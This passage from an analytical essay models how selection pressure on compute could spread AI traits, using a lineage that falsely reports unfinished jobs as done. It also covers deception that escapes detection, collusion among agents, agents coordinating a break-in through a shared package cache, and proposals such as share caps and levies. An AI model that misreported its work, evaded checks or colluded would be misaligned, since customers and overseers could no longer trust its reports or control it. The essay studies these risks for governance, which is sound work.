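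The comparison is weakest where failures are hard to see. Plane crashes make the news, but A's customers may never learn that a job marked as finished wasn't. Boudry and Friederich concede two other differences. AI has so many uses that regulators can't list its ways of failing as they can for a reactor, and its inner workings are obscure. On the second point, they compare AI developers to potato breeders, who sometimes produced poisonous varieties by reactivating a dormant gene. But Boudry and Friederich see no reason why either difference should favour selfishness in particular.

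They also consider an AI that works out what its evaluators want and hides its true motives. They argue that this objection assumes the selfishness it sets out to explain, and that deception would be a Darwinian problem only if it built up over many generations without provoking developers to select against it. Harris's model answers the first point, since deception in the model needs no motive and spreads because deceptive programs receive more compute. It doesn't answer the second, because it leaves out the developers' response.

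### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller and colleagues, who distinguished the breeder scenario from the ecosystem scenario in *Evolvable AI*, thought the domestication argument was too reassuring. Boudry answered their objections in his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which he later condensed into a commentary for PNAS.

One objection was that nobody controls all the breeding. Anyone can copy and modify a published model, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry compared this to medieval farming, where thousands of people bred crops and dogs without a central plan. He added that breeders with different tastes should produce many different kinds of AI, making it less likely that one selfish type will emerge everywhere.

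Having many independent owners changes the outcome only if their tastes differ. Suppose lineages A and B start with equal shares of ten data centres, which are the same size and have independent owners. Nine owners allocate chips by revenue, so A's compute grows 5 per cent faster than B's per period in their centres, and the tenth always splits the chips evenly. After 50 periods, A has 92 per cent of the chips in nine centres and half in the tenth, or 88 per cent overall. Ten independent owners produce nearly the same result as one if most of their customers like to hear that the job is done.

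Müller and colleagues also objected that platforms may select for engagement or for evading filters, even if the original developer selected for docility. Boudry agreed that this could do social harm, as when tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, but traced the harm to human intentions. Distinguishing human intentions from an AI's own helps predict whether AI will want to dominate anybody, but it is less useful for predicting whether A's false reports will spread, because customers with no bad intentions can reward them.

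The hardest disagreement is about control, which Müller and colleagues expect to weaken as developers select for cognitive ability. Boudry replied that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. This is good evidence that skill doesn't automatically bring a desire to escape. But an AI agent that writes reports to the people who decide whether to keep it running might influence their decision, which a chess program can't do in this way.

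Boudry doubts that current AI development is close to an ecosystem. One of Müller and colleagues' examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents modify themselves and the better versions produce further versions. Boudry pointed out that people had picked the coding tests used to judge which agents are better. He contrasted it with Tierra, a simulated world where parasites evolved as small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time without human judges.

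### Judging by behaviour alone

In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues again discussed the limit on what breeders can see. They called evaluation by behaviour alone "phenotypic", after the biological term for an organism's visible traits. They added that making AI more useful tends to make it less controllable, and that deceptive systems could gain leverage over people.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry conceded that evaluators will probably see only surface behavior, but noted that dog breeders worked for millennia without any idea of genetics. He also argued that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds.

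Lineage A's compute depends on people's decisions, because false reports win it customers and therefore chips. This can happen even if A's copies don't know or care about it.

Punishing the behaviour that evaluators detect can also favour behaviour that they miss. Suppose a deceptive lineage's compute grows 5 per cent in each period in which the owner doesn't notice the deception, and the owner takes away half of its compute whenever he does. An honest lineage stays the same size. In the long run, a deceptive lineage caught in one period out of ten shrinks by about 2.5 per cent a period, while one caught in one period out of twenty grows by about 1.2 per cent a period. The penalty therefore removes deception that is easy to detect but lets deception that is harder to detect spread.

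Boudry accepts this logic for feral AI, agreeing that attempts to eradicate it would select for evasion. The numbers are some evidence that the logic can also apply to domesticated AI. Dog breeders had an advantage over AI developers, because a dog can't adapt its behaviour to what it has learned about dog shows. But developers can retrain a system when they discover a deception, and Boudry observes that AI companies invariably do.

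### Measuring whether a system can evolve

Whether an AI system is domesticated or close to feral is a matter of degree. The measurable thresholds that Rana and Singh want would rest on five properties, and lineage A, with its 100 permitted copies, does rather badly on them:

| Property | Does lineage A have it? |
|---|---|
| It can start its own instances | No |
| Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to successors | Yes |
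| Rewriting, fine-tuning or merging can change it | Yes, when its developers update it |
| Rewards, engagement, market performance or similar pressures select among versions | Yes |
| It can act through browsers, cloud services or workplace systems | Depends on the job |

A cap on copies affects only the first row. Rana and Singh would permit a system's release only if it meets conditions such as not deploying itself without supervision, having variants that developers can revoke, and passing tests of whether it accepts being shut down. Lineage A could meet all of these conditions and still gain chips every period, because its owner provides them. Rana and Singh also don't say how much of each property is too much.

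### A city of research agents

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a working system in which a human controls the compute and AI agents compete for it. Its main members are a few hundred *principal investigators*, a term for scientists who lead research groups. Each is a persistent agent that belongs to a lab and has its own memory and record. Including the agents that have worked under them, the system has about ten thousand researchers.

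All the labs draw on a single pool of credit, denominated in dollars of compute. A human "mayor" governs the pool without assigning anybody a task, and allocation runs in a cycle:

1. The mayor issues a call for proposals to chosen labs, with a budget and a time horizon.
2. Each investigator in those labs either writes a proposal or declines and explains why.
3. Three AI judges score every proposal independently. One judges the method, one whether the work is worth its cost, and one whether it is bold enough to be worth the bet.
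4. The highest-ranked proposals receive grants within the budget, and unspent credit returns to the pool.

The cycle creates no new investigators, but a grant lets an investigator direct a group of about a hundred agents. A count of all running agents would therefore rise and fall with funding, while a count of investigators would stay the same even as compute moved from one lab to another.

Asaria and colleagues report that labs filed about 150 proposals in the first few rounds, and a few dozen won grants. No human had to act between the opening of a call for proposals and the first project reports. The mayor's only research direction was to improve the early training of language models. The labs converged on building a model from a smaller trained one instead of starting from scratch. One lab found that this reached the same quality with about 30 per cent less compute. Other labs that tested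 the underlying claim didn't all agree, so the mayor has opened a new call to settle it.

The boldness judge scored proposals about twelve points lower than the other two judges did on a 100-point scale. Asaria and colleagues can't yet tell whether the judge is too harsh or the proposals are too timid. If the panel adds up the scores, harshness that lowers every proposal's score equally doesn't change who gets the compute, because only the differences between proposals matter, just as only relative growth matters in the replicator equation.

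Credit goes to proposals, so a lab loses none of it when an experiment fails. This protects honest negative results, which would be at a disadvantage if the mayor rewarded successes. It also means that the immediate selection is for proposals that look good to the judges. Harris's advice to use objective criteria is hard to follow here, because nobody can test research that hasn't happened yet. *Skeptic* investigators, whose role is to replicate or refute other labs' results, offer a later check, though they have to compete for credit too.

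Asaria and colleagues expect cumulative advantage, in which early success leads to more success regardless of merit, as soon as reputation affects funding. They treat the judges' access to reputation as a setting that designers can change, and suggest remedies such as a lottery among near-ties. They haven't yet reported the effect.

A simple calculation shows how it could arise. Suppose two equally good labs compete for one grant after another, and the gap between their scores varies by chance with a standard deviation of ten points. Each past grant adds one point to a lab's score for reputation. A lab that is one grant ahead wins the next one 54 per cent of the time, a lab five ahead wins it 69 per cent of the time, and a lab twenty ahead wins it 98 per cent of the time. Because the labs are equally good, only luck decides at first which one pulls away. But if one lab's proposals read two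 points better than its research deserves, it wins the first grant 58 per cent of the time, and reputation then magnifies that advantage.

### What the allocator controls

People who allocate compute can reverse the direction of selection. In the first period of the data centre example, the average rate of misreporting per chip rose by 0.49 points because A's compute grew 5 per cent faster than B's. If the owner pays only for jobs that a checker confirms, the two lineages grow equally fast and the rate does not change. If the owner penalises false reports so that A's compute shrinks by 5 per cent while B's stays constant, the rate falls by 0.51 points.

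The owner can also set the pace. A needs 45 periods to go from half of the chips to nine-tenths, which takes less than a year if he reallocates chips every week and more than eleven years if he does so every quarter. A slower schedule gives him more time to find out what he is rewarding.

An owner can't easily reward good work without also spreading whatever traits go with it. When Pilgrim and colleagues penalized their agents for long answers, accuracy fell as well. Giving every lineage the same chips regardless of what it did would stop selection between them, but then the owner would have no reason to compare them.

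People can reverse the selection most easily early on. After one period, undoing A's gains means moving 24 chips. After 50 periods, A has 1,840 of the 2,000 chips, and giving B back its half means moving 840 chips and the customers' work that runs on them. The owner could still do this in an afternoon if he were willing to lose the customers who prefer A's reports. In the society of researchers, the mayor can cut the pool of compute, and the agents cannot enlarge it. But if an owner with competitors takes chips away from A, his customers may go to another data centre and ask for lineage A there.

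## Could limits on shares stop what limits on copies leave running?

An owner who takes chips away from lineage A may lose customers to a data centre that doesn't. A regulator could remove that worry by applying the same rule to every data centre, and that rule could limit each lineage's share of compute instead of its number of copies.

Different rules of this kind interfere with selection at different points. A ceiling makes further chips useless to A. Redistribution stops A's gains from carrying over, and a lottery weakens the link between A's traits and its growth. Equal votes, or a ban on spending earnings on compute, would stop A from turning one advantage into another.

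### A ceiling on compute

In the running example, A's chips grow 5 per cent faster per period than B's. If no lineage may hold more than 60 per cent of the chips, A reaches the limit in the ninth period, and the average rate of misreporting per chip stops at 34 per cent instead of climbing towards 50.

That works because only one lineage misreports. Suppose instead that ten lineages each hold a tenth of the chips, that five of them misreport and grow 5 per cent faster, and that the ceiling is 20 per cent. After 50 periods the five together hold 92 per cent of the chips, or about 18 per cent each, so all of them are still under the ceiling. The misreporting rate per chip is 47 per cent, the same as with two lineages and no ceiling.

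A ceiling also shifts selection toward efficiency, because once A reaches it, A can grow only by getting more work out of each chip. If A doubles its speed and B doesn't, A does 75 per cent of the work with 60 per cent of the chips. Using less compute is harmless in itself, but in the simulated market the pressure to use fewer tokens also made the answers less accurate.

### Redistribution each period

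Suppose the owner lets the lineages grow, then collects a fraction τ of everybody's chips and divides the pool equally between A and B. If *s* is A's share, next period's share is:

*s*′ = (1 − τ) × 1.05*s* / (1 + 0.05*s*) + τ/2

The part with 1.05 in it is the replicator equation, and τ/2 is A's half of the pool. A's share settles where *s*′ equals *s*, which gives a quadratic equation:

0.05*s*² + (1.025τ − 0.05)*s* − τ/2 = 0

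With τ at 2 per cent, A settles at about 83 per cent of the chips instead of taking everything. With τ at 10 per cent, it settles at about 60 per cent.

| Pooled each period | Where A's share settles | Misreporting, average per chip | Share A gains each period before pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 46% | 0.4 points |
| 2% | 83% | 43% | 0.7 points |
| 5% | 69% | 38% | 1.0 points |
| 10% | 60% | 34% | 1.2 points |
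| 50% | 51% | 30% | 1.2 points |

The last column shows that A still gains share every period, and the pool takes exactly that much back. Heavier levelling increases the gain that has to be undone, because it leaves B with more chips to lose. Redistribution therefore limits the outcome of selection without removing the pressure. If the owner ends a 10 per cent pool after A's share has settled at 60 per cent, that share passes 90 per cent within 37 periods.

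A's developers also still have a reason to increase its advantage. With the same 10 per cent pool, doubling that advantage from 5 to 10 per cent raises the share at which A settles from 60 to 68 per cent.

### Lotteries, equal votes and separate money

If the owner gives out a tenth of the chips by lottery each period, A does roughly as well on average as it would with a 10 per cent pool, but luck matters more. A narrower lottery would decide only close calls, as Asaria and colleagues suggest for their society of research agents.

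When the two labs compete for grants without a lottery, a lab whose proposals read two points better than they deserve wins 58 per cent of the time. If the funder draws lots whenever the scores are within ten points, that falls to 55 per cent, and with a twenty-point band it falls to 51 per cent. The lottery lowers the win rate of a lab whose research really is two points better by just as much. It also helps most before a lab has built up a large lead. A lab that its reputation has put twenty points ahead still wins 92 per cent of the time with the ten-point band, because the scores are usually too far apart for the funder to draw lots.

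Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, shared their fishing grounds in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher then moved along one spot each day. The fishers policed the system themselves, without any outside authority. It evened out access to good water, though presumably a more skilful fisher still caught more.

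If ten lineages each have one vote on how to divide a data centre's chips, A can't remove a ceiling on shares by itself, even if it has 80 per cent of the chips. But the votes themselves don't limit A's growth under the existing rules, and A can use its chips to do favours for five of the others in return for their votes, which would give it a majority.

The last option is to keep an agent's earnings from buying it more compute. Tomašev and colleagues discuss a special currency for AI agents, with regulated exchange into ordinary money, as a partial barrier between agents' markets and the human economy. They mainly worry that a crash among fast-trading agents could spread to the human economy. The same barrier could stop agents from spending their earnings on chips, provided that regulators also controlled what the currency could buy. If earnings buy half of the chips and the owner shares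 out the other half equally, A settles at 51 per cent (the 50 per cent row of the table).

Tomašev and colleagues point out that a complete barrier would make the agents useless, because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. No single firm can set the barrier's strength, because it depends on everyone's choices together.

### Ways round the limits

The pool pays out equally per lineage, so A's owner can gain by splitting A into several lineages. If he registers a second company that runs the same model, A's side collects two-thirds of a 10 per cent pool, and its combined share settles at 75 per cent instead of 60. With nine registrations against B's one, it settles at 93 per cent, and it would settle at 90 per cent even if A had no growth advantage. Equal payments per lineage favour whoever has the most lineages, which brings back selection on head count. Paying the pool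 out according to verified human customers would remove this incentive, but would require someone to verify the customers.

Splitting chips between companies also gets around a ceiling on shares. If two companies each run A on 45 per cent of the chips, both comply with a limit of 60 per cent, but A runs on 90 per cent of the chips in total.

Lineages that are really separate can still form coalitions. Asaria and colleagues cite simulated markets in which an enforced governance structure cut severe collusion among language-model agents from 50 per cent of runs to 5.6 per cent, whereas a written instruction not to collude made no reliable difference. Forbidding messages wouldn't be enough, since pricing agents that see only each other's prices can still keep prices above the competitive level. Agents can also organize without permission. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity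 evaluations organized a break-in at Hugging Face by leaving each other messages in a shared package cache. A few days later they had task assigners, recruiters and cryptographic signatures.

A lineage can also hire compute that it isn't allowed to own. Suppose lineages A and B each have 1,000 chips, and neither may buy more. If A pays B's copies to do 300 chips' worth of its work, A directs 65 per cent of the compute, but its measured share of the chips is still 50 per cent.

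Finally, some influence doesn't depend on how much compute an agent uses. The small model that approved every purchase order used 1 per cent of its firm's compute. An agent that drafts the regulator's rules could be just as influential while using less.

### Who would count?

A share needs a numerator and a denominator, and different people may hold each. Reid and colleagues sort deployments of agents into three tiers by how much governance the agents have in common:

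- One organisation governs every agent, like the owner of a single data centre who can read his own meters.
- Several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and none of them can act alone on the whole system.
- Agents operate through public infrastructure with no central authority.

A limit on shares is easy to enforce in the first case. In the second, cloud companies could enforce it together if they pooled their usage data. In open environments nobody knows the total, and Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the things still missing.

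Competing data centres that wrote a compute meter together would still have to worry about cheats hidden in its code. Assadi describes a 2015 contest for programs that look harmless to expert readers but contain a hidden trick. Entrants wrote software to confirm whether an object was a real warhead under a nuclear disarmament treaty. The winning program changed the number of bytes it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material passed.

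Deciding what counts as one lineage may be harder than measuring its compute. If the regulator groups AI systems by owner, a published model can exceed the limit without any single owner doing so. Suppose 300 unrelated firms each run A on 0.2 per cent of all chips. A's share is 60 per cent, but it isn't clear which firms should cut back. If the regulator traces weights, it will miss a rival trained on A's output, although that rival may report jobs exactly as A does. Grouping systems by behaviour would catch the rival, but also systems that behave alike only because their developers trained them in similar ways.

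### What the limits would cost

One objection to limits on shares is that they would stop compute from flowing to the more useful systems. The loss in output depends on how much more useful those systems are. If each of A's chips does 5 per cent more good work than each of B's, holding A at 60 per cent of the chips reduces total output by about 2 per cent compared with giving A all of them. If each of A's chips does ten times as much, the reduction is 36 per cent.

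This objection depends on the assumption that the system gaining compute is the more useful one. Ely and Szentes (2024) question that assumption in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, which models profit-maximising firms that use AI to produce and promote AI. In the model, machines that distort production in favour of machines can displace machines that produce efficiently, and whether competition prevents this depends crucially on how transparent the AI is. Lineage A is a simple case, since customers pay for reports they can't check. A ceiling or a pool limits A in the same way whether A is better or only looks better, so it does a lot of harm in the first case and very little in the second.

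Rivals that didn't adopt the rule would gain too. Suppose two countries start with equal compute, divided evenly between A and B. A's chips multiply by 1.05 each period and B's stay constant. One country pools a tenth of its chips each period and splits them equally between A and B. This limits A's share within that country, but after 100 periods the country has only 22 per cent of the two countries' combined chips, and A has 91 per cent of the combined total.

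That calculation assumes that A's success adds chips to the country it runs in. If A only takes customers from B at home, the levelling country loses nothing.

### Bostrom's argument for coordination

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point about rivals in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined people running software copies of human minds, with the most competitive copies outsourcing their thinking to specialised modules until nobody conscious is left. In a milder version, the copies stay conscious but do nothing except work. He called beings who keep consciousness and their hobbies *eudaemonic* agents, and asked whether they could survive the competition.

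Bostrom distinguished two ways the eudaemonic agents could lose. They could run out of resources and die out, or they could persist "in undiminished numbers" while controlling an ever smaller fraction of the world's wealth. He considered the second outcome a disaster too, because the resources would go to waste. A lineage quota guarantees only B's numbers, so it protects B from dying out but not from losing its share of wealth.

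One of the two possible remedies Bostrom saw is to prevent unwanted variants from arising. Error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfect, but new variants also come from learning, upgrades and new combinations of modules. Blocking those would require a static society that bans experiment. Prevention would also come too late, since some people already have the competitive traits.

The other option is to change what succeeds. Bostrom preferred taxes and subsidies to bans because they leave the outsourcing in place where it is most productive. The running example supports him. A levy of 4.8 per cent of chips per period on any lineage that misreports would cancel A's 5 per cent advantage, whereas a 10 per cent pool that treats everyone alike still leaves A with 60 per cent. Splitting A doesn't help its owner, because the levy applies to every part. The regulator needs to detect misreporting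 but doesn't need to define a lineage.

Whoever imposes such a tax must have no competitors. A local power could steer the evolution of its own agents, but if that made it less productive, less scrupulous powers would outgrow it, and selection would resume among the powers themselves. Powers that foresaw this might abandon their policies before anyone had overtaken them. Bostrom concluded that only a *singleton* could control evolution permanently. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine, or even a self-enforcing moral code.

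He didn't claim that the bad scenarios were the default, and he noted that a singleton might increase other risks, such as that of an oppressive regime becoming global and permanent.

### Later replies

Assadi, of the Center for the Governance of AI, agrees that competition can lead to a world almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but there were more of them, so they tended to win fights over land.

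He thinks three things could stop this: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a strong advantage for defence, which would let a group ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. For lineage B, the nearest equivalent might be customers whom A can't win over because they are on long contracts.

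Anyone who accepts this list can calculate a minimum risk of an unchosen future by multiplying the chances that each of the three fails to appear, given that the ones before it have also failed to appear. If each chance is 70 per cent, the risk is at least 34 per cent. These figures are only meant to illustrate how confident someone has to be about at least one of the three to dismiss the risk.

Countries have sometimes coordinated without a single ruler, as when they agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Assadi also mentions a proposal that countries put down deposits in advance, which they would lose if they broke a treaty. Cloud companies could do the same for a ceiling on compute. If a company would earn $10 million by breaking the ceiling and lose a $20 million deposit if caught, cheating would lose money on average when inspectors catch it more than half the time.

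Assadi doubts that efforts of this kind would achieve much, because if competition shapes history whatever leaders decide, it probably shapes their attempts to restrain it too. He shares Bostrom's concern about tyranny and adds that a world government without competitors might slowly decay. But he notes that countries keep many rules that put them at a disadvantage, such as tight restrictions on nuclear power. A rule can survive for decades while it makes a country poorer, as long as the loss is small or circumstances change before it adds up.

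### Would the pressure be too weak to matter?

Another reply accepts the logic of selection but disputes the size of the effect. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (Yudkowsky, 2007) argues against the claim that limited resources and competing replicators are enough for evolution. The Price equation depends on covariance, so if the replicators hardly differ, the average hardly changes, however well their small differences correlate with success.

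His example was a microscopic machine that builds copies of itself from encrypted instructions. If one bit flips, the decrypted result is gibberish, so errors can't be inherited that way. An assembly fault might still pass from parent to offspring and shorten copying time, say from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. With that advantage, the faulty type would need about 660 million generations to grow from 1 per cent of the population to half. The population couldn't keep doubling for that long, because after 270 doublings the machines would outnumber the atoms in the visible universe. Selection could continue past that point only if a large part of the population kept dying and being replaced.

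The same arithmetic gives a very different answer for A and B, where a lineage that grows 5 per cent faster per period goes from 1 per cent to half in 94 periods. Its advantage is millions of times larger than the machine's because it comes from a difference in how developers built the two systems, not from a copying fault. Nothing has to die to free up resources, since the owner reassigns chips that are already running.

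Yudkowsky's conditions are for evolving complex new features, which takes many rounds of selection. A commenter on the essay replied that one round of selection on an existing type can do harm, for example if a single machine lacks the switch that stops it from copying. A type with one-millionth of the compute and a 5 per cent advantage reaches half of the compute in 283 periods, without any new feature evolving.

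The view is more persuasive for advanced AIs that check themselves. Assadi notes that such systems needn't age or die, could store their goals with error correction, and could return to an earlier state if the goals drifted. Bostrom suggested that a mind could give a trusted copy of itself the authority to reverse any change the original wouldn't have approved. The checks don't have to be perfect. If a drifting variant grows 5 per cent faster, finding and restoring 5 per cent of its compute each period is enough to shrink it.

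*Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* argues that no such checker could keep up inside a fully autonomous AI, one that maintains its own hardware without people. The checker would have to detect changes in the system, model their effects on the world, and correct the harmful ones. It would miss some at every step, and selection would favour whatever it missed. A companion essay, *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?* (2025), adds that all physically stored code remains subject to selection, no matter how sophisticated the algorithm that runs on it.

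That is a good reason to think control would leak, but not that the leak would be large. Whether a missed variant matters depends on its growth advantage, how much of it the checker finds, and how long the system runs, and the argument includes no numbers for these. A variant with an advantage of one part in a million would take about 4.6 million periods to grow from 1 per cent to half, which leaves plenty of time to find it.

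Careful checking also needs someone who wants the error corrected. An AI that guards its own goals wants this, and so does an owner whose copies start to waste his chips. But misreporting brings A's owner more customers, so he has little reason to restore the honest version. B's developers have a reason to object, but they can't change A's code.
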